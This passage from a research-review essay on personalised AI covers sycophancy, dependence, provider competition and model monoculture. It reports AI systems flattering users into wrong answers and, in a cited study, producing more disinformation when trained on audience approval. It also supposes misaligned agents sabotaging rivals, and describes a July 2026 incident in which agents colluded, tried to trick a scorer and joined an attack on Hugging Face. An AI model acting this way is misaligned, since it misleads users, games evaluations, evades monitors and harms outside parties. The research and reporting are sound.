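Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a broader test in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages that invite a model to agree, and counted agreement as a failure only if the model should have challenged the user. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference,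 and the correct profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

These tests deliberately pressure models, so they don't measure how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use. Jain and colleagues used real conversations, but from only 38 students. Still, in all three experiments, a short description of the user or their beliefs could make a model noticeably more agreeable. The large differences between models suggest that developers can reduce the effect, but a model that does well on one test may do badly on another. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's wrong moral answer 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% of the time with Mem0.

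Pooled preferences can also teach models to flatter people, though the effect looks weaker than many researchers assumed. In three collections of human feedback, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, often because the user was right. The margin evidently depends a great deal on whom a developer asks. When users made false moral claims, it was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers, but slightly negative in a dataset from five countries that researchers designed to capture diverse values.

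### Does it make people dependent?

The results on dependence are more reassuring. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long survey about the person, and the third's had no personal information.

People felt closer to the chatbot over time, but personalisation did not measurably add to this. At the end, participants could earn a bonus for suggesting unusual uses for a household object, and some of the AI's ideas were impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of these than the others. After the first session, the personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous, though this gap narrowed over the week.

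Other results were less reassuring. Disclosure of personal details rose faster in the group with the memory chatbot, although people in that group didn't report being more open. They also accepted somewhat more of the AI's plausible ideas. By the end, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation were less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey group were not. The researchers hadn't registered all of these comparisons in advance, so some may be chance findings. They had also designed the trial to detect moderate effects, and it lasted only five days.

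A longer trial gives similar results for memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 3,534 British adults and assigned 2,028 of them to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied whether the model remembered previous chats, and adjusted its internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant showing emotion, joking and expressing interest in the user as a friend might.

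People clearly noticed the AI's memory, but it had almost no effect on their attachment or wellbeing. It made them slightly more likely to see the AI as a friend, by 3 points on a 100-point scale. Relationship-seeking behaviour had larger effects. It raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points and their intention to seek AI companionship by almost 6, without improving their emotional or social health. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one additional person showed signs of dependence, wanting the AI more while liking it less.

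A personalised system could still produce this behaviour indirectly. People rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A system that learned each user's preferences from the first few ratings would give many people a companion-like model that they later enjoyed less and found harder to give up. That model would be aligned with what they said they liked, but perhaps not with what they would want for themselves.

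### Does it make information one-sided?

Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and healthcare, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. The history alone made no significant difference, but when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%, although most students had presumably not meant to reveal their politics.

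A model can shift towards a user's opinions because the user has stated them, or because it infers them from a label such as "conservative" or "student". *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates these causes by testing models when the user discloses an identity, an opinion, both or neither. The models' political positions changed with what users disclosed. Inferring opinions from a label relies on a stereotype, so someone with unusual views for their group could get answers slanted towards opinions they don't hold.

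The effect of this on people's beliefs over time is less clear. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises research which found that conversational AI search can lead people to see fewer opposing views and become more polarised, even when the underlying model is meant to be neutral. On the separate question of deliberate persuasion, Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which tailoring arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions added little to their persuasiveness, and another in which messages tailored to people's personalities worked significantly better than generic ones. A slight slant might still add up over ten years of asking the same assistant about politics, and no trial has run for anywhere near that long.

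### Which limits should every user share?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of rules, in which a lower level can't override a higher one. The top level is the law, which rules out things like child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Below that, each provider sets its own limits on legal but contentious uses, such as whether to allow far-right or far-left jokes. Users control the rest, including reading level, style and what the model remembers.

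Provider rules are the easiest of these to enforce as long as the provider runs the model, and the provider can change them quickly when a new kind of harm appears. But users haven't voted for them, and when a few companies serve nearly everyone, their rules can work like private law.

Law-following AI, an idea associated with the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, would rely more on the top level. An agent would refuse to break the law for its user, just as a human employee should. Laws are public and apply to every provider, and in a democracy people can vote to change them. But laws differ between countries, some are unjust, and many are too vague for an agent to apply without a judge. Plenty of harmful behaviour is also legal, such as booking five restaurants for one dinner.

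Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, give users a larger role by letting them choose "constitutions", sets of rules for things like a vegan lifestyle or Jewish dietary law, and decide how strictly the agent must follow each one on a scale from 1 to 5. A separate AI checks the agent's plans against these rules before the agent acts. It also enforces a "universal ethical floor" that users can't remove. On benchmarks of harmful requests, the system reduced harm scores by up to 98.3%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it refused every request in one of the sets.

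Those benchmarks mainly test the floor. They don't measure whether an agent on setting 3 for veganism behaves as its user expects, which is the personalised part of the proposal. The floor also reflects particular people's choices. It draws on work by an organisation in which some of the researchers are involved, and people who disagree about values would probably disagree about parts of it too.

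Thinking Machines' worry about capture applies to any shared limit, because whoever controls the limit can change what everyone's AI will do. Keeping shared limits few and narrow would reduce the damage from capture, since controlling a ban on helping to make biological weapons gives someone much less power than controlling how everyone's AI answers political questions. But fewer, narrower limits would also let more of the smaller harms through.

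### Who sets the limits once users hold the weights?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues' middle level depends on the provider staying in control. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights so that "people can make it their own". People who download a model can switch off any separate checking system, including one like Watson and colleagues', and retrain the model to weaken its built-in guardrails.

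| Type of limit | If the provider runs the model | If the user has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Applies to the provider and the user | Still applies, but the authorities may learn of a violation only after the harm |
| Provider's guardrails in the weights | Hold unless users find a way round them | Hold until somebody trains them away |
| Separate checks on requests and plans | The provider can make them compulsory | The user can remove them |
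| User's own constitution | Works within the provider's rules | May be the only rules the model follows |

Retraining a model can cost as little as $15 on Tinker. Thinking Machines could refuse to run a harmful training job there, but it can't stop someone from running the same job on their own hardware. A provider's last chance to act is therefore before it releases the model. Safety tests at that stage, like the ones planned for Inkling 2 Small, can only find dangers that the testers think to look for.

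Thinking Machines accepts that people who can shape a model can also shape it for harm. It quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technology's useful and harmful sides are too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs". The company says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking away people's ownership of them. This is still only an aim, and it may be very hard to achieve, because an owner who can change any weight can also change the ones that make the model refuse.

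Other people can still limit what a privately owned model does. A bank can reject an agent's payment, a website can block the agent, and a court can hold its owner responsible. Even users who own their model's weights would usually have to rent machines to run a near-frontier agent, and the company that supplies the machines could impose its own rules.

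## Can competition between misaligned models give users aligned results?

Most people will never train their own model, so they will depend on companies whose interests differ from theirs. Competition between those companies might protect them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a user can sometimes do nearly as well with several misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model. The proof assumes that the companies are biased in different directions and that the user is good at choosing between models.

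### The game and its main condition

The user has to choose an action, such as prescribing a particular treatment, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't fully know. The providers' models have useful information about those facts, but each provider also cares which action she takes. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model will respond to anything she types. In practice, it does this by deploying a finished set of weights. The user then sees how the models behave, decides how to question them, and acts on what she learns.

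The proofs describe what happens in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no provider can do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the utilities of the *k* providers. The main condition, approximate market alignment, is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and state

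|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

In words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities is always within ε of the user's own, apart from a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the providers' utilities. The condition can hold even if no single provider shares the user's goals.

### Two drug companies and a doctor

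Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has a mild illness and would do best without any drug. Sponsor A cares about the patient's health, but adds 0.1 to its payoff if the doctor prescribes its own drug and subtracts 0.1 if she prescribes its rival's. Sponsor B does the reverse.

| Doctor's choice | Benefit to the patient | Sponsor A's utility | Sponsor B's utility | Average of the sponsors |
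|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drug A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Drug B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The biases cancel, so the average equals the patient's benefit and ε is zero. Suppose also that the doctor can't tell this patient from a seriously ill one who needs drug A, and that without help she prescribes A to both. Sponsor A would happily leave things that way. But sponsor B's utility rises from 0.35 to 0.50 if its model tells her which patients need no drug, and she will prefer B's model if it does. (The seriously ill patient benefits so much from drug A that sponsor B wants her to prescribe it there too.)

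Suppose both sponsors now get an extra 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug, perhaps because every prescription gets patients used to taking medicine.

| Doctor's choice | Benefit to the patient | Sponsor A's utility | Sponsor B's utility | Average of the sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drug A | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Drug B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

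The shared bonus doesn't cancel. Both sponsors now prefer drug A for this patient, so neither gains by telling the doctor that the patient needs no drug, and switching models doesn't help her. The constant *c* doesn't remove the bonus either, because the bonus applies to the two drugs but not to prescribing nothing. The best constant is −0.15, which leaves ε at 0.15.

Adding a third drug company with the same bonus would change nothing. Adding an insurer that lost 0.3 on every prescription would help a great deal, because an average with half the weight on the insurer and a quarter on each of the original two drug companies would again equal the patient's benefit. The result therefore depends on whether some provider is biased in the opposite direction, which a large number of providers does not guarantee.

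### Three guarantees

All three results compare the user with someone who has a single, perfectly aligned model. In the first, the user can question every model before she acts. If a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the models together know, then in every equilibrium her utility is at most 2ε below what that model would give her.

In another version, she tries all the models and then uses only the best one, as a company might before it signs a contract. The same 2ε guarantee holds, whether or not a perfectly aligned model could convey everything she needs.

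This version can be proved by contradiction. Suppose an equilibrium left the user more than 2ε worse off than a perfectly aligned model would. Any provider could then switch to that model's rule, and she would choose that provider. No provider gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the switch can't raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities. That average stays within ε of her own utility (plus a constant) before and after the switch, so her utility can't rise by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption. So if she were that much worse off, at least one provider would gain by serving her better. She doesn't have to know the weights or combine the models' answers herself.

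The remaining result covers a user who is not perfectly rational. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports her current estimate of each action's value. At the end she picks an action at random, with better ones more likely. Her information and the models' must also be substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. She then falls short of the best she could do with all the information by at most the sum of 2ε, an error from the conversation ending too soon, and ln(*n*)/λ, where *n* is the number of actions and λ measures how reliably she picks the best one.

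With ten actions and a λ of 10, the last term is 0.23. The formula guarantees a conversation error of at most about 0.15 only after roughly 10²⁵ rounds. Real conversations might settle much sooner, since this is a worst-case bound, but the bound is not a practical assurance.

### Do real models come close to the condition?

Market alignment could arise by accident if every developer tries to build an aligned model and misses in a different random direction. Collina and colleagues calculated how many models would then be enough for a simple average to come within ε of the user's utility, with a probability of failure of at most δ:

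*k* > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

For 10 actions, 100 states, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this gives 530 models. Their errors also have to be independent, which is doubtful because most variants come from a few base models and different developers' models often share biases.

A well-chosen weighted average can need far fewer models. One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to judge like an everyday person, simulated the user, and the same model with 100 reworded versions of those instructions simulated the providers. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single simulated provider, which means the typical error was about 31% lower. On MovieLens, where the target was people's average film ratings, the mean squared error was about 75% lower and the typical error about 50% lower.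 The best combinations used only about 18 simulated providers for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens. A simple average did badly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single simulated provider.

These tests provide little evidence about rival companies, because all 100 "providers" were one model with different instructions. A more realistic test used OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions, to compare individual people's answers with those of nine language models. Weighted combinations of the models again came closer to people's answers than any single model did. But the models were only answering a survey, and nobody checked how their developers would want users to act. All three tests also measured average error, whereas the theorems require a limit on the worst error for any action and state. A combination with low average error can still fail badly on a decision where every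 provider has the same bias.

Collina and colleagues also simulated small versions of the game, with up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, even in her worst equilibrium. In most cases, adding a second provider helped her considerably.

### Many users, and why personalisation helps

The first paper covers only a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. In its personalised game, a provider can commit to a different conversation rule for each user, as a chatbot with memory can. In its anonymous game, a provider has to use one public rule for everybody. The paper gives open-weight models and anonymous API access as examples of the anonymous game.

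The condition for the personalised game is weak market alignment. It has two parts, which need to hold only approximately:

- Provider *j*'s utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user: *U*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ. Here *F*ⱼᵢ measures how much the provider likes what user *i* does, and λⱼᵢ is how much weight it gives to that user.
- User *i*'s utility is a combination of the parts that concern her: *u*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ᵢ.

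None of the λs or *w*s can be negative. If the condition holds, every user in every equilibrium of the personalised game does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information all the relevant providers share. A provider can improve what it offers one user without changing what it tells anyone else, so the argument for a single user applies to each user separately. The condition has to hold only for some group of providers, and the guarantee still holds if others enter the market.

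Under the same condition, a single public rule can leave all users uninformed. Suppose two users can each guess a number from 1 to 20. Both providers know the number. A user gets 1 for guessing correctly and 0.1 for not guessing, so without information she is better off not guessing. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 guesses correctly and 0.75 if user 2 doesn't guess. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped.

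| What the providers do | User 1 | User 2 | Provider 1 | Provider 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Provider 1 tells everyone the number | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Provider 1 tells only user 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Provider 1 tells user 1, and provider 2 tells user 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the providers have to treat all users alike, saying nothing is an equilibrium, because telling everyone would lower a provider's payoff by 0.5. If they can personalise, provider 1 gains by telling only user 1, and provider 2 then gains by telling user 2. Both users end up fully informed, and both providers are worse off than if they had said nothing. Economists know a similar effect from pricing, where companies that can offer each customer a personal price may compete away their own profits.

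Strong market alignment gives users good results in the anonymous game in many cases. It requires each provider's utility to be close to a non-negative combination of the users' own utilities, *U*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ, and each user to get some weight from at least one provider. Providers may favour some users over others, but they can't have goals that benefit no user. If one rule is best for all users at once, such as revealing everything, user *i* loses at most 2ε/λᵢ*, where λᵢ* is the largest weight that any provider gives her. If no such rule exists, a provider can use the first round to ask who the user is and then give her a suitable answer. Users have no reason to lie, but this takes up a round and brings personalisation back in.

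In the anonymous game, the arrival of a new user can make an existing user worse off. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything, and her payoff is 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would much rather keep uninformed, so it stops informing anyone, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. In the personalised game, the first user would keep her guarantee.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. Errors were roughly 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one (30–40% in the detailed results), although the two errors measure different things. The weak test measures how well each group's preferences can be reproduced from the models', and the strong test measures the reverse. People with very conservative views were consistently the hardest political group to match.

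The division by λᵢ* matters more than the 40%. The worst-served political group had a factor 1/λᵢ* of about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. If the weak error were 0.05 and the strong one 0.07, a user could lose up to 0.10 in the personalised game but up to 2 × 0.07 × 7 = 0.98 in the anonymous one, which is almost the whole scale. When models were chosen at random, adding one or two more made the factor much smaller, so variety among providers helps here too.

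### When another model makes users worse off

In these theorems, a provider can adopt any conversation rule, but many companies that sell AI products have to choose from existing models. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that choose a model from a shared pool to maximise their market share. It finds that enlarging the pool can reduce users' welfare.

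In their example, half the users are of type A and half of type B, there are two platforms, and each user goes to whichever platform serves her better.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for type A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Quality for type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With only the first two models, one platform picks model 1 and serves type A, and the other picks model 2 and serves type B. Average quality is 0.85. When model 3 arrives, the first platform switches to it because it is slightly better for type A. The second platform now earns 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 from type B alone, but it could earn 0.42 by switching to model 3 too and taking half of all users. After it switches, average quality falls to 0.84. Type A gains 0.01, while type B loses 0.03 because neither platform offers model 2 any more.

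The loss is small, and the example shows only that such a loss can happen. In simulations with image generators, Wei and colleagues found that adding platforms improved users' welfare, though never to the best possible level. New models increased variety only if they differed enough from existing ones, and a strong model that resembled the leader made the market more uniform.

They cite Taitler and Ben-Porat's *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2024) for the claim that adding models can reduce welfare, but that paper is about the arrival of a single AI service. Taitler and Ben-Porat modelled competition between an AI company and a human forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and found that users can end up worse off than if the AI had never existed. The title refers to a traffic paradox in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

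Suppose the AI gives each user 3 units of value in the first round after training and half as much in each later round, as its knowledge goes out of date. The forum gives each user 1 unit per round if everyone uses it and nothing if it is empty. Once everyone has moved to the AI, nobody gains by going back alone, so the company can keep all its users without paying to retrain. After six rounds each user has received 5.9 units from the AI, compared with the 6 they would have received if everyone had stayed on the forum. After twenty rounds the totals are about 6 and 20. A rival AI company that retrained more often could give users a better alternative, and competition currently pushes developers to release new models every few months. But if they all relied on the same forum for fresh training data, its decline would hurt them all.

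### Can users tell which model serves them best?

The guarantees depend on users choosing the model that is actually best for them. If a user prefers a model that flatters her, a provider that switches to perfectly aligned behaviour may lose her, and the proof no longer works.

People seem to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than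 the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Asking people what they want may not reveal this preference, because their stated wishes can differ from what they prefer in an actual conversation (*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 2026).

Developers who train on such choices may get worse behaviour. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained them on the versions that simulated audiences preferred. On social media, the trained Qwen model beat the untrained version in 57.5% of contests, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The Llama model's sales pitches also became more popular, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons. Although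 the models were instructed to stay truthful, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, the exception being Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell.

El and Zou found that deception grew under the kind of competitive pressure that is supposed to protect users, although most of the absolute rates were low and the audiences that trained the models were also AI. The assumption that users judge well is more believable for a company that can check whether code runs or forecasts come true than for someone who wants advice about a divorce. Poor judgement by users is a particular worry in the personalised game, because information about users can make models more sycophantic.

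### Collusion, broken commitments and power

In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but providers may still gain by agreeing to change together. With the two drug sponsors and no shared bonus, such an agreement would do no harm. Their utilities always average out to the patient's benefit, so a deal that made both of them better off would also help the patient. In the guessing game, however, each provider gets 0.25 when they compete and 0.75 when they both stay silent, so an agreement to say nothing would triple their utility and leave each user 0.9 worse off. Because there are so few base-model developers, they might reach such an understanding without a secret meeting, since each could notice that the others were holding back.

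Providers also have to keep their commitments. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a model has fixed weights, which are expensive to train, though they acknowledge that agents which remember and change over time may need a different theory. A company that hosts a model can change its instructions, memory or weights after a customer has tested it, and the customer may find it hard to leave. Open weights are a much firmer commitment, because the provider can't alter a copy that a user has already downloaded, but they belong to the anonymous game, where the guarantees are weaker. Personalised services have the better guarantee, but each user sees only her own version, so outsiders would struggle to notice a broken commitment.

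Even a perfect result would be user alignment only, because outsiders whom the user harms have no say in which model she picks.

Finally, the argument assumes that the user always makes the last decision and that providers can affect the outcome only through what their models tell her. Collina and colleagues suggest that the players could themselves be AI systems whose training went wrong. Such a system might sabotage its competitors or act without asking her, and the prospect of losing her as a customer would then not deter it. An agent that already controls her bank account and email has some freedom to act without asking her, even without a decisive strategic advantage. Competition can discipline models only while users can reject their advice and switch providers.

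## Do systems built on the same few models fail together?

Competition protects users only if some models get right what others get wrong. A hospital that uses one AI model to check another also relies on the two making different mistakes. In a monoculture, where many decisions depend on the same or very similar models, a mistake in one system is likely to turn up in the others.

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of dangerous prescriptions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same prescription in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If each misses a share *p* and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

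p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.0025 + 0.0238, or about 2.6%, ten times as many. Once the first checker has missed a prescription, the second also misses it more than half the time.

Adding more checkers may help very little. A correlation of 0.5 can arise if something the checkers have in common leads them all to the same verdict on half of the cases, and they judge the other half independently. Even ten such checkers would all miss the same 2.5% of dangerous prescriptions.

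Correlation makes mistakes happen together without changing their average number. If 1,000 hospitals use independent systems that each fail on 5% of days, about 50 systems fail on a typical day and almost never more than 80. If the hospitals all use one system, it fails at every hospital on about one day in twenty and at none on the other days. When the systems are independent, a patient can go to another hospital if one fails.

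### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop that has no variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Under fairly mild conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would make better hires on average if both kept their recruiters.

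Suppose, with invented numbers, that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The values below assume the Mallows model, a standard formula in which rankings with more mistakes are less likely.

| Who uses the algorithm | Average value of firm 1's hire | Average value of firm 2's hire |
|---|---|---|
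| Neither firm | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| Firm 1 only | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both firms | 123.6 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than before. The loss comes from the firm that hires second, which has to take the next name on a shared ranking that may be wrong. A separate recruiter might have found a good candidate whom that ranking put too low.

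The loss here is only about 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between about 59% and 60.5% of the time. Above that range, both firms gain from using it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Slightly worse average decisions are therefore a weaker reason to fear monoculture than large simultaneous failures or mistakes that always fall on the same people.

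### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Customers could avoid a monoculture by using different models, as long as those models fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. For questions that two models both got wrong, they counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

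| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs did. Accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average and both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time, even if they come from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

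These figures measure whether two models fail in the same way when both fail, so they aren't the ρ in the formula above. But they matter to anyone who compares two models' answers to catch mistakes, because two identical wrong answers look like confirmation. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

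Some of this agreement is harmless. Certain wrong options would tempt anyone, and some test questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option because the test was flawed.

Flawed questions probably can't explain everything, though. The newer *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one option was attractive but incorrect.

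Systems that make the same mistakes can all reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75% would get none.

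Monoculture is bad for the applicants ranked lowest, but not necessarily for applicants as a group. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that it can help applicants on average. Firms fill about the same number of jobs either way, and the applicants they want get several offers and can choose the job they like best.

### Similar answers to open questions

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers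 to a request typically came from about eight models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers make the effect look larger than it is. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will be similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

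Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

People have also compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so the models may just be reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike. The convergence seems real, but nobody has shown how large it is for the everyday requests that Jiang and colleagues studied.

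### Do variants of one base model add variety?

Changing a model's instructions adds much less variety than changing the model. In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) had six small open-weight models play Scattergories, a word game where players might have to name a fish that begins with S. An answer scores only if nobody else gives it. He ran each model with 33 combinations of instructions and randomness settings, and some of the instructions asked for creative answers that no one else would think of. When a program grouped all 198 versions by how they ranked the possible answers, the groups matched the six models exactly.

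Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with instructions. Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its metaphors much more varied by their numerical measures, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. Instructions may mostly lead a model to give its less common answers more often, without adding many new ones.

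Retraining a model probably does more to change which mistakes it makes. In the Hugging Face results, sharing an architecture (as variants of one base model do) raised agreement on errors from roughly 40% to 47%, so related models still made many different mistakes. But that increase is an average across related models, and some of them are nearly identical. Two Llama models on Helm, one of which Meta built by adding vision to a model from the other's line, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

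Giving a billion users their own memories on one base model would therefore do little to prevent shared failures. Thousands of retrained variants would do somewhat more. Separate providers also help, but less than you would expect from their number, especially when customers all choose the most accurate models.

### The July 2026 incident

Copies of one model can also act together, which the formula for two checkers leaves out. In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, intending each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

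The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended flaws in the test. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that an internal OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

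This probably happened both because agents with the same weights and similar impossible tasks tended to look for the same way out, and because communication let them share the work. We can't tell from the incident how much each contributed. Sharing weights wasn't strictly necessary, since a different model also took part, but both models came from OpenAI and may have had similar training. Agents from several companies might have cooperated less, or just as much.

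About 500 of the 1,200 copies stayed out of the attack, and the 1,200 were a small part of everything OpenAI had launched. (These counts are approximate because there were so many records that METR had to analyse them with AI agents, which were often unreliable.) But when one company runs tens of thousands of copies, a tendency that appears in only a few per cent of runs can still produce hundreds of cooperating agents. If the company also uses the same model to monitor its agents, the monitor may treat this behaviour as acceptable.

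### Do diverse groups find better solutions?

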